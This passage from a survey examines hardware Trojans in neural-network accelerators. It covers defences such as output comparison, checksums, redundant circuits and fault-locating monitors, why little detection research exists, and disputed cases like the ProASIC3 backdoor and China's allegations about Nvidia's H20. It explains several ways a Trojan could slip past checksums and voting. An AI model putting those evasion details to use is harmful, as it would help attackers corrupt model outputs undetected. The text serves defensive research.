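The owner also has to choose the sample unpredictably. One version of the Trojan in *FINN-Tro* acts on inferences 5, 10, 15 and so on. An owner who checked inferences 1, 101, 201 and every hundredth one after that would never catch it.

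The best evidence that comparing results works on real hardware comes from accidental faults. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) borrowed 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because their accelerators sometimes miscalculated without warning. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same language model on both. The healthy servers always produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

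Ma and colleagues compared the outputs of individual parts of the model and found errors on 12 of the 15 servers. On one of them, only about one value in 135 trillion was wrong in the affected type of calculation. When they compared the gradients (the numbers that training uses to adjust the weights), they found at least a tiny difference on all 15.

### Different rounding and shared Trojans

That experiment relied on identical hardware. Two different devices often disagree slightly even when both work correctly, because computers round most of their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, if a device keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

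*Hawkeye* (2026) considers an auditor who wants to repeat a graphics processor's computation on an ordinary processor, and attributes differences between the results to details such as rounding and the order in which numbers are added. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that outputs matched bit for bit in all its tests on the same model of graphics processor, but that none matched between an A100 and an H100, two generations of Nvidia chip.

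An owner who compares the outputs of identical devices can require an exact match, but the devices may contain the same Trojan. Devices from different suppliers are less likely to share one, but the owner has to tolerate small differences in their outputs. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary for mixed hardware, and *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation.

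A tolerance still limits what a Trojan can do. If each logit may differ by up to 0.05, a Trojan that stays within that tolerance can change the answer only when the top two logits are within 0.1 of each other. In a language model, one different token can change everything that follows, so the second device should receive the first device's tokens and check the logits one step at a time.

Many small accelerators avoid the problem by using integers, which add up to the same total in any order. Two such accelerators can produce exactly the same outputs if they also round the same way between layers.

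Buying devices from two suppliers doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Both suppliers may have bought the same memory controller, for example. If it contained the Trojan designed by Zhao and colleagues, a fractal image would make both devices zero their activations. If a counter triggers the Trojan instead, two devices that process every input will reach the trigger together, and their wrong answers may match. A device used only for 1% spot checks counts much more slowly, so its answers would usually still be correct when the first device's Trojan activates.

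### Checksums on matrix multiplication

A checksum can test a multiplication without repeating it. An accelerator computes most layers as a matrix product, C = AB, where each row of A is an input and each column of B holds one neuron's weights. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The same totals can be calculated from the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15:

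1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a Trojan changes the 50 to 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check adds about one multiplication for every 4,096 used to compute the product.

*V-ABFT* (2026) describes a second checksum that multiplies each value by a weight based on its position. If the weights are 1 and 2, the change from 50 to 58 makes this checksum 16 too high. Dividing 16 by 8, the error in the first checksum, gives 2, so the wrong value is in column 2. Subtracting 8 from that value corrects it. The method assumes at most one error per row.

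An attacker can break that assumption. One payload in *FINN-Tro* swaps two logits, which leaves their sum unchanged, so a plain checksum would miss it wherever the owner applied it. A position-weighted checksum would detect the swap. An attacker who knew the position weights could still choose several changes that cancel out, but secret random weights would make this very difficult.

A checksum also covers only the steps between where it is computed and where it is checked. All the payloads in *FINN-Tro* act after the last multiplication, so a check on that multiplication would miss them. If the accelerator reported its logits, the owner could add those up instead, and the payload that adds 255 to one class would make the total 255 too high.

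For the Trojan in *Evil from Within*, the result depends on where the row sums of B come from. If the accelerator calculates them from the weights in its buffer, it uses the attacker's replacements on both sides of the comparison, so the totals match. If the owner calculates them in advance from the model file, the totals will usually differ, even for images without the trigger patch, because the accelerator uses the replacement weights for every image. Nobody appears to have tried this on that Trojan, though the experiment would take little effort.

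### How much a checksum misses

The two totals should match exactly for integers, but rounding makes them differ slightly for floating-point numbers, so the owner needs a threshold for how much difference to accept. The standard formula for this threshold doesn't work for large matrices in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning.

In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) set a threshold by experiment instead. Khosla ran 20,000 multiplications of random matrices on one model of graphics processor, measured how much the totals differed in normal operation, and extrapolated to a threshold that would give one false alarm per million multiplications. Even that rate could be a nuisance, because a language model that does 200 multiplications per token would trigger a false alarm about every 5,000 tokens.

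Khosla then flipped bits in the products. The checksum caught 76% of single flips in the exponent, which sets a number's size, and 78% of flips in the sign. It caught only 5% of single flips in the upper bits of the mantissa, which holds the number's digits, and none in 600 tests on the lowest bits. In a sample of those lowest-bit flips, the values changed by 0.4% to 3.1%.

Changes that small can alter the network's answer if an attacker chooses them. Raising a logit of 6.9 by 3% gives 7.1, enough to overtake a logit of 7.0. Khosla's flips were random, so the detection rates don't show how often a checksum would catch a Trojan designed to keep its changes below the checksum's threshold.

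Results on hardware with real faults were worse. Ma and colleagues added a checksum to their 15 faulty servers, using 32-bit numbers so that the standard formula applied. The checksum raised frequent alarms on only one server. They suggest the errors may have been too small to cross the threshold or may have occurred outside the multiplications. Computing the checksum may also have made the faults rarer by changing the load on the chips.

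Error-correcting codes apply a similar idea to stored or moving data by attaching extra bits that must agree with it. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) uses one to detect Trojans that insert malicious instructions into a processor. Palumbo and Salvador report that it caught every activation, with no false alarms, using 72 lookup tables. In an accelerator, such a code could protect weights as they leave memory. But anyone can calculate the extra bits of a standard code, so a Trojan that replaced a weight could supply matching ones.

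### Copies of the most vulnerable parts

A chip can also check itself by running a calculation on several copies of the same circuit and taking a majority vote. In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski studied which parts of an accelerator most need copies. They designed accelerators for three compact image classifiers (MobileNet V2, ShuffleNet V2 and GhostNet) using approximate multipliers, which save space and energy by giving slightly inaccurate products. The classifiers had to recognise German traffic signs, either speed-limit signs alone or all 43 types.

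The researchers put a Trojan into one processing element at a time. In most layers, four elements processed the centre of the image, where the sign usually is, and twelve processed the edges. The table gives the range of results across the networks and sets of signs.

| Element attacked | What the Trojan did | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4–9% |
| Fully connected layer | Made the multiplier less precise | 5–9% |
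| Convolution | Made the multiplier less precise | 4–14% |
| Max pooling, edges | Chose the smallest value instead of the largest | 8–12% |
| Max pooling, centre | Chose the smallest value instead of the largest | 16–35% |
| ReLU6, edges | Let values leave their normal range of 0 to 6 | 68–73% |
| ReLU6, centre | Let values leave their normal range of 0 to 6 | 73–91% |
| Classification | Chose the smallest value instead of the largest | 100% |

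Sun and colleagues conclude that the convolution and fully connected layers are robust to this kind of Trojan. But the Trojans in those layers made much smaller changes than the others, since they only switched a multiplier to a less precise mode that the chip already used for the edges of the image. The Trojan in *Evil from Within* did far more damage by changing weights in a final layer. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the harm done by these particular payloads than for judging which layers are safe.

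Their first defence makes three copies of each vulnerable element and takes a vote, which increases the area by 6–10%. They report that protecting every element this way would double the area, although three full copies would normally triple it.

The second defence adds only 0.2–0.4%. It uses two spare elements to check the working ones in turn, instead of copying every element. When a working element's output differs from the majority, a backup replaces it. A full round of checks takes 52 to 148 clock cycles, so a Trojan that stays active would have very little time to do harm. A Trojan that acts for a single cycle would usually escape detection, because the spares check the elements one after another, and the ShuffleNet design has 144 ReLU6 elements to check.

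The researchers then assumed that the attacker knew about the defence and chose the most damaging element still unprotected. Misclassification fell from 100% to 9–14% with the first defence and to 5–14% with the second. These figures come from software that imitated the circuits and depend on the attacker being able to alter only one element. If the attacker changes the RTL for a ReLU6 element before the designer copies it, all the copies will contain the Trojan and produce the same wrong value, so voting will not correct it.

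### Copies with different circuits

In *ResiLogic*, Sheikh, Shoker and colleagues (2024) try to prevent copies from failing together by building them differently. Their software rewrites a circuit's logic using rules such as a + b = b + a, producing versions with different gates but the same function. A designer can then assemble each copy from different versions of its parts.

They tested this on 16-bit adders, each made of four smaller adders chosen from ten versions. To imitate a supply-chain attack, they fixed a wire at 0 or 1 at the same place in every part the copies had in common. They measured how often the copies gave the same wrong answer. For three identical copies, the failure probability was about 0.7, no better than for a single adder. With different versions, it ranged from 0.6 down to about 0.1, and the most varied design needed almost the same area as three identical copies.

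The improvement depends on the attacker tampering with only one version. That may be realistic if the versions come from different suppliers, but less so if one tampered design program processes them all or one foundry can recognise an adder whatever gates it contains. A wire stuck at 0 or 1 is always faulty, whereas a Trojan stays inactive until triggered, and the trigger could reach all the copies at once. Sheikh and colleagues argue that their method would suit systolic arrays, but they tested only adders.

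### Locating a faulty element

Once an owner knows that an array gives wrong answers, locating the faulty element would let the chip stop using that element. Liu (2023), in *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, proves that 2N − 1 is the minimum number of monitors needed to locate any single faulty element in an N-by-N systolic array.

The monitors go along the right and bottom edges. In Liu's model, an error spreads to every element below and to the right of its source. If the element in row 3, column 2 is faulty, the monitors on the right edge raise an alarm from row 3 downwards, and those on the bottom edge from column 2 onwards. The first alarm on the right edge gives the row, and the first on the bottom edge gives the column. The two edges share a corner, so there are 2N − 1 monitors in total. All of them are necessary. Without the monitor at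 the end of row 3, a fault there would look the same as one at the end of row 4.

A 256-by-256 array has 65,536 elements but needs only 511 monitors, which Liu estimates would take up 0.36% to 0.45% of its area. With 255 monitors, the owner could narrow the fault down to four elements.

The proof covers only one faulty element, and Liu leaves multiple faults to future work. But an attacker has no reason to put a Trojan in only one element. In a four-by-four array, suppose Trojans are active in row 2, column 4 and in row 4, column 2. Together they set off exactly the same alarms as a single fault in row 2, column 2, so the owner would disable a healthy element and leave both Trojans in place. Engineers usually describe a processing element once and repeat it across the array, so a Trojan in that description would be in all 65,536 elements.

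A Trojan may also break the assumption about how errors spread. In the array Liu describes, a Trojan that changes only a running total would corrupt the elements below it but not those to its right. The monitors would then show its column but usually not its row.

Each monitor also needs the correct result in advance, because it compresses the values passing through it into a short signature and compares this with a stored one. That works for a fixed test input, but the test would catch the Trojan only if its trigger were active at the time.

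### Hiding memory access patterns

Another approach is to hide information the Trojan needs. Zhao and colleagues proposed doing this with oblivious RAM, which moves data around in memory and adds extra reads and writes. Their Trojan would then be unable to identify which data to check for a fractal.

Disguising the addresses protects only against Trojans that receive them in disguised form, such as one in the memory controller. The Trojan in *Evil from Within* also relies on addresses, but it is inside the accelerator, where it could read them before they are disguised. Disguising the addresses would not stop a Trojan triggered by a counter or by values inside the network.

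It may also require the chip to move dozens of blocks of data for each one it needs. Jin and colleagues have doubts about it because of this extra traffic, since accelerators already depend heavily on memory.

### Making the Trojan larger

Clements and Lao suggested in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* that adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, could make a Trojan easier to detect. If the training makes the model resistant to small disturbances, the attacker has to alter more neurons to change an answer, and the larger disturbance may show up in side-channel measurements.

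They described this as ongoing work and reported no test of it. Their results do show that a network's design can affect how many neurons an attacker has to change. In one set of attacks on MNIST, they had to change 0.09% of the neurons in the fifth layer (about five) when activations had no upper limit, and 1.51% (about 89) when the network limited activations to between −1 and 1. For CIFAR-10, the number in the fifth layer rose from about three or four to 47.

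That is a large increase, but it came from limiting the activations, and adversarial training might have a much smaller effect. Clements and Lao note that defences of this kind are harder to apply to Trojans, which disturb hidden layers instead of the input. The extra neurons mainly enlarge the payload, so a dormant Trojan might be almost as hard to detect as before. Making the earlier layers more robust would not help against the Trojan in *FINN-Tro*, which can change the answer by altering a single logit.

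## Why has so little detection work been done, and how real is the threat?

Nobody appears to have asked researchers why so few of them try to detect Trojans in accelerators. Several obstacles are documented, but we can only infer that any of them caused the shortage. One test is whether the same obstacle held back people who attack accelerators or look for Trojans in other chips. If they faced it and did the work anyway, it can't be the whole explanation.

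### Secret designs and missing test circuits

Secrecy makes detection harder. *HOACS* (2024), a paper on protecting data in off-the-shelf processors, points out that logic testing depends on the netlist. Buyers of finished chips rarely have it. Even on an FPGA, encryption typically protects the configuration file from inspection, according to *HAMLOCK*.

But attackers face the same secrecy, and they got around it by using designs that anyone can download or buy, such as FINN's and Xilinx's. A team with a new detector could do the same, so secrecy doesn't explain why researchers so rarely test detectors on open designs, though it may explain why they don't test them on the newest commercial chips.

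The lack of shared accelerators with known Trojans is a better explanation. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues still listed benchmarks for accelerator security as an open question in 2026, so the lack is documented. An attack team needs only the Trojan it has just built, whereas a detection team needs many, preferably built by other people. Researchers who work on other chips can get Trojan examples from Trust-Hub. It is still an inference that the lack of examples held detection back. The cause could also run the other way, with nobody having much reason to build a collection because so few people work on detection.

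### Equipment, chips and publication

In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov put the price of a conventional setup for measuring a chip's power use at $50,000 to $100,000, and the components of a newer one at under $100. Those figures are more than a decade old, and Skorobogatov was promoting the cheaper technique, but many university laboratories could afford either setup.

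The chips are probably a bigger expense, because a fair test of power measurement needs many copies of the chip. In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), the security researcher Robert Graham wrote that every change to a chip's design costs millions of dollars in new masks, then added a correction saying that changing a single metal layer costs less. An attack team can avoid this cost by stopping at a simulation, as most have done. FPGA boards are much cheaper, but they don't show how a manufactured ASIC would behave.

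Design checks don't require a chip, so cost doesn't explain why there are so few. Chen and colleagues found five accelerator Trojans using only verification software.

Detection papers are also harder to write than attack papers. An attack needs to succeed only once, but a useful detector has to find Trojans its designers have never seen. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a general survey, gives the great variety of possible Trojans as one reason they are hard to detect. This variety may discourage researchers, but that is only an inference, and software backdoors also vary a lot without having put people off. Perhaps this is because a software team can train a large set of backdoored models to develop a detector, as Xu and colleagues did, while building a varied set of infected accelerators takes far more work.

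*HAMLOCK* includes no hardware detection test, but USENIX Security, a leading conference, still accepted it. This is only one case, but it is some direct evidence about incentives because it shows that researchers can publish a hardware attack without anyone having searched the hardware for it.

### No confirmed incident

The same paper acknowledges a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving deep learning accelerators. This wording does not rule out isolated cases, but the precedents the paper names are backdoors in other hardware, military-grade FPGAs and secure boot modules.

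A company that has never heard of an infected accelerator has little reason to pay for a detector. This is also an inference, and it seems to be only part of the answer, because research on Trojans in other chips grew into a large field with hardly any incidents. *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on evading Trojan detectors, lists three examples in real silicon. Researchers built two of them. One weakened a random-number generator of the kind in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, and the other gave a program privileges it should not have had. The third, the military-grade FPGA, is the only one found in a product, and people still disagree about what it was.

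The US government has funded work on chip security anyway. *ATTRITION* mentions two programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency. SHEATH is specifically about hidden Trojans in hardware, and AISS, which involves the design-software company Synopsys, aims to automate the design of secure chips. Worry about a future incident can evidently lead governments, at least, to fund such work, but most of that worry has been about chips in general rather than neural network accelerators.

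### The backdoor in a military-grade FPGA

The chip was the ProASIC3, an FPGA developed by Actel, a US company that later became part of Microsemi. Customers store valuable designs in it, and Actel's documentation said nobody could read them back out because the chip had no circuitry for doing so.

In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported a backdoor in Actel's ProASIC3. Like most chips, the ProASIC3 has a test port (JTAG) that accepts commands from outside. The researchers generated programming files with Actel's software and used them to work out which commands performed which operations. They then sent the chip every other command they could, in different combinations, and recorded its power use through a 20-ohm resistor in the supply line. The traces let them distinguish commands with different functions. Using a more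 sensitive measuring technique of their own, they extracted a secret key that makes it possible to read the customer's design.

Skorobogatov and Woods called this a deliberately inserted backdoor. Manufacturers often leave undocumented test commands in their chips, but the researchers argued that this one was different because it gave access to data the chip's security was supposed to protect. They did not establish a motive.

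An early draft became public in May 2012, and many readers took it as proof that China had sabotaged American military chips. Skorobogatov denied saying so, and ZDNet Australia's *China not behind US military chip backdoor* quotes him as blaming Actel itself. The confusion is understandable, though, because his web page includes a letter to governments about an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer".

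Graham thought the backdoor was probably a debugging feature. Chip designers often buy the JTAG block ready-made and leave it in the finished product, and a secret key is one way to keep outsiders from using its more dangerous commands. Graham considered it highly improbable that a foundry had added such a complex function, but noted that a foundry could more easily flip a bit to enable something Actel had meant to disable.

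Microsemi said the chip had "no designed feature" for getting around a customer's security (Evertiq, 2012). In a longer response, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), the company described an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis. It said this facility was disabled in every chip it shipped and that only a customer's own passcode could open it. The researchers replied that a single key worked on four families of chips, and that Microsemi did not tell customers about a special fuse they had to program to protect themselves. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings and confirmed that the researchers had found the factory test interface.

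If that account is right, the two sides eventually agreed on the circuit's purpose and disagreed mainly about whether to call it a backdoor. Either way, it was a serious security hole, and replacing the chip was the only complete fix. But nobody has published evidence of malicious intent, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of a hardware Trojan. It is also a poor precedent for a foundry secretly altering a customer's accelerator.

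It is more encouraging as an example of detection, because two outsiders found a hidden function in a commercial chip without seeing its design. However, this function responded whenever someone sent the right command and key. The same kind of search would find much less evidence of a Trojan that activates only on a rare image or after a long count.

### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

The best-known allegation about an AI chip concerns Nvidia's H20, which the company developed for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The concern was that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*), and nobody alleged that the chip changed a model's answers.

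The regulator's two grounds were that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had supposedly said Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. China Daily (2025) reported the same grounds. TRT World (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that "serious security issues" had come to light, but the statement described no measurement, circuit or affected chip. The regulator asked Nvidia to supply the evidence.

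Nvidia immediately denied the allegation and repeated the denial in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In the post, Nvidia argues that hackers could exploit a hidden off-switch. It cites the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 with built-in official access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a reasonable argument against building a backdoor, but it doesn't prove that the H20 lacks one, and the post includes no test results that a customer could check.

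Both sides had other interests at stake. Washington had let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that Chinese authorities then required a security review of Nvidia's processors and urged companies to buy domestic ones in the meantime. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reports that a state media article described the H20 as not environmentally friendly, advanced, or safe. These interests don't make the allegation false, but they are a reason to want technical evidence before believing it.

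In November 2026, the US congressman Bill Foster said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could build the location tracking that a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, would require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator had some basis for calling the technology mature, but his account doesn't show that Nvidia hid a tracker in the H20.

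Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had put tiny malicious components on server motherboards. Apple, Amazon and the motherboard company Supermicro disputed the report, and no technical evidence for it has appeared. Even if the report is true, it describes parts added to a board rather than a change inside a chip.

### What an attacker needs

There is no confirmed case to study, so how realistic the threat is has to be judged mostly by what an attack would require. The published attacks differ a lot in their requirements.

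| Attack | Access to the hardware | Knowledge of the model | How the attacker activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FINN-Tro* | Alters the compiler that generates the design | None | Waits for a counter |
| Zhao and colleagues | Sells the memory controller | None | Supplies a fractal image |
| Clements and Lao | A place in the supply chain | Every weight | Supplies one chosen image |
| *Evil from Within* | Inserts the circuit, then reaches the device again in use | A copy of the model | Loads new weights, then shows a patch |
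| *HAMLOCK* | Foundry, design house or FPGA tools | Full access, and the ability to change weights | Shows a patch |

*HAMLOCK*, the last of these, requires the most from an attacker. On an FPGA, it assumes the attacker can corrupt the software that produces the configuration file and knows where the model's weights will be stored in memory. On an ASIC, the attacker needs the netlist or layout. They also need a few ordinary inputs to the model, and the finished circuit must stay within tight limits on area, delay and power.

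In one version of the attack, the victim downloads an altered model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, then hires a dishonest manufacturer to put it on a chip. This takes some luck, because the attacker can't choose who downloads the model or which manufacturer they hire. The other version seems more plausible, because the customer gives a clean model to a manufacturer that alters both the model and the chip.

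*HAMLOCK* describes the technical barrier as low because its circuit only compares a few bits. The circuit is simple, but getting it into someone else's chip is difficult, and the cost of doing so is unknown. Graham's figure of millions of dollars for new masks may not apply, because if an insider alters the layout before the foundry makes the masks, the customer pays for them. An outsider would first have to recruit an employee or break into a well-guarded company.

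The team also exclude general-purpose GPUs and CPUs. They study small devices with tight energy limits, which need custom accelerators, whereas manufacturers design GPUs mainly for high throughput in data centres and desktops. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the Nvidia processors at the centre of public debate over AI chips. GPUs are not necessarily safer. A GPU runs many different models, so an attacker would have trouble knowing in advance which numbers to change, but a Trojan that can be programmed later, like the one in *Evil from Within*, might get around this.

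### Easier ways to do the same damage

Most attackers who want a model to give wrong answers have easier options than a hardware Trojan. They can poison its training data or publish a tampered copy, neither of which requires an accomplice at a chip foundry. Software tampering has also happened in practice, and *HAMLOCK* cites reports of malicious code in models on Hugging Face.

An attacker can also go through the host processor, for instance by compromising its operating system, as Lee and colleagues note. The attacker can often do this from another country and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a mistake in a hardware Trojan is permanent once the chip is manufactured.

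Even intelligence agencies have used easier methods than altering a chip's circuitry. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from 2013 onwards described NSA staff intercepting servers and network equipment on the way to customers and installing covert firmware. The documents are much better evidence of state tampering with the supply chain than either the ProASIC3 or H20 cases.

A hardware Trojan is more attractive to attackers when the target's software is well protected. It would also suit a supplier who already has access to the design, since getting that access is the hardest step. A military programme that buys custom accelerators through a long supply chain has more reason to worry than a shop that runs an image classifier on a standard board, but how much more is guesswork because there are no incidents to count.

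### Who pays for checks of AI chips?

No public programme from 2025 or 2026 appears to fund or require checks for Trojans in AI chips specifically. The NSA's 2026 guidance on ASIC threats and the 2025 white paper by Rekhi and colleagues could help someone plan such checks, but they cover chips in general. China's security review of Nvidia processors comes closest to such a programme, but its methods and results do not appear to be public.

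The Chip Security Act would not fill this gap, because its purpose is to stop smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the law taking effect, that version would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The options include periodic inspections at the customer's site and signals that reveal a chip's location. An inspector could confirm that a chip was at the right site without learning anything about its circuitry.

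The bill may soon become law. Newsroom America describes it as one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, presumably the same ones.

If the government chose location signals, the law could make Trojan detection slightly harder. The chip would contain an authorised function that sends its location to someone other than its owner, and a foreign buyer might reasonably regard that as a payload. Comparing the chip with its layout would not flag the function, because it would be part of the official design. A monitor for unexpected activity might flag every location signal unless the manufacturer told the buyer what to expect.
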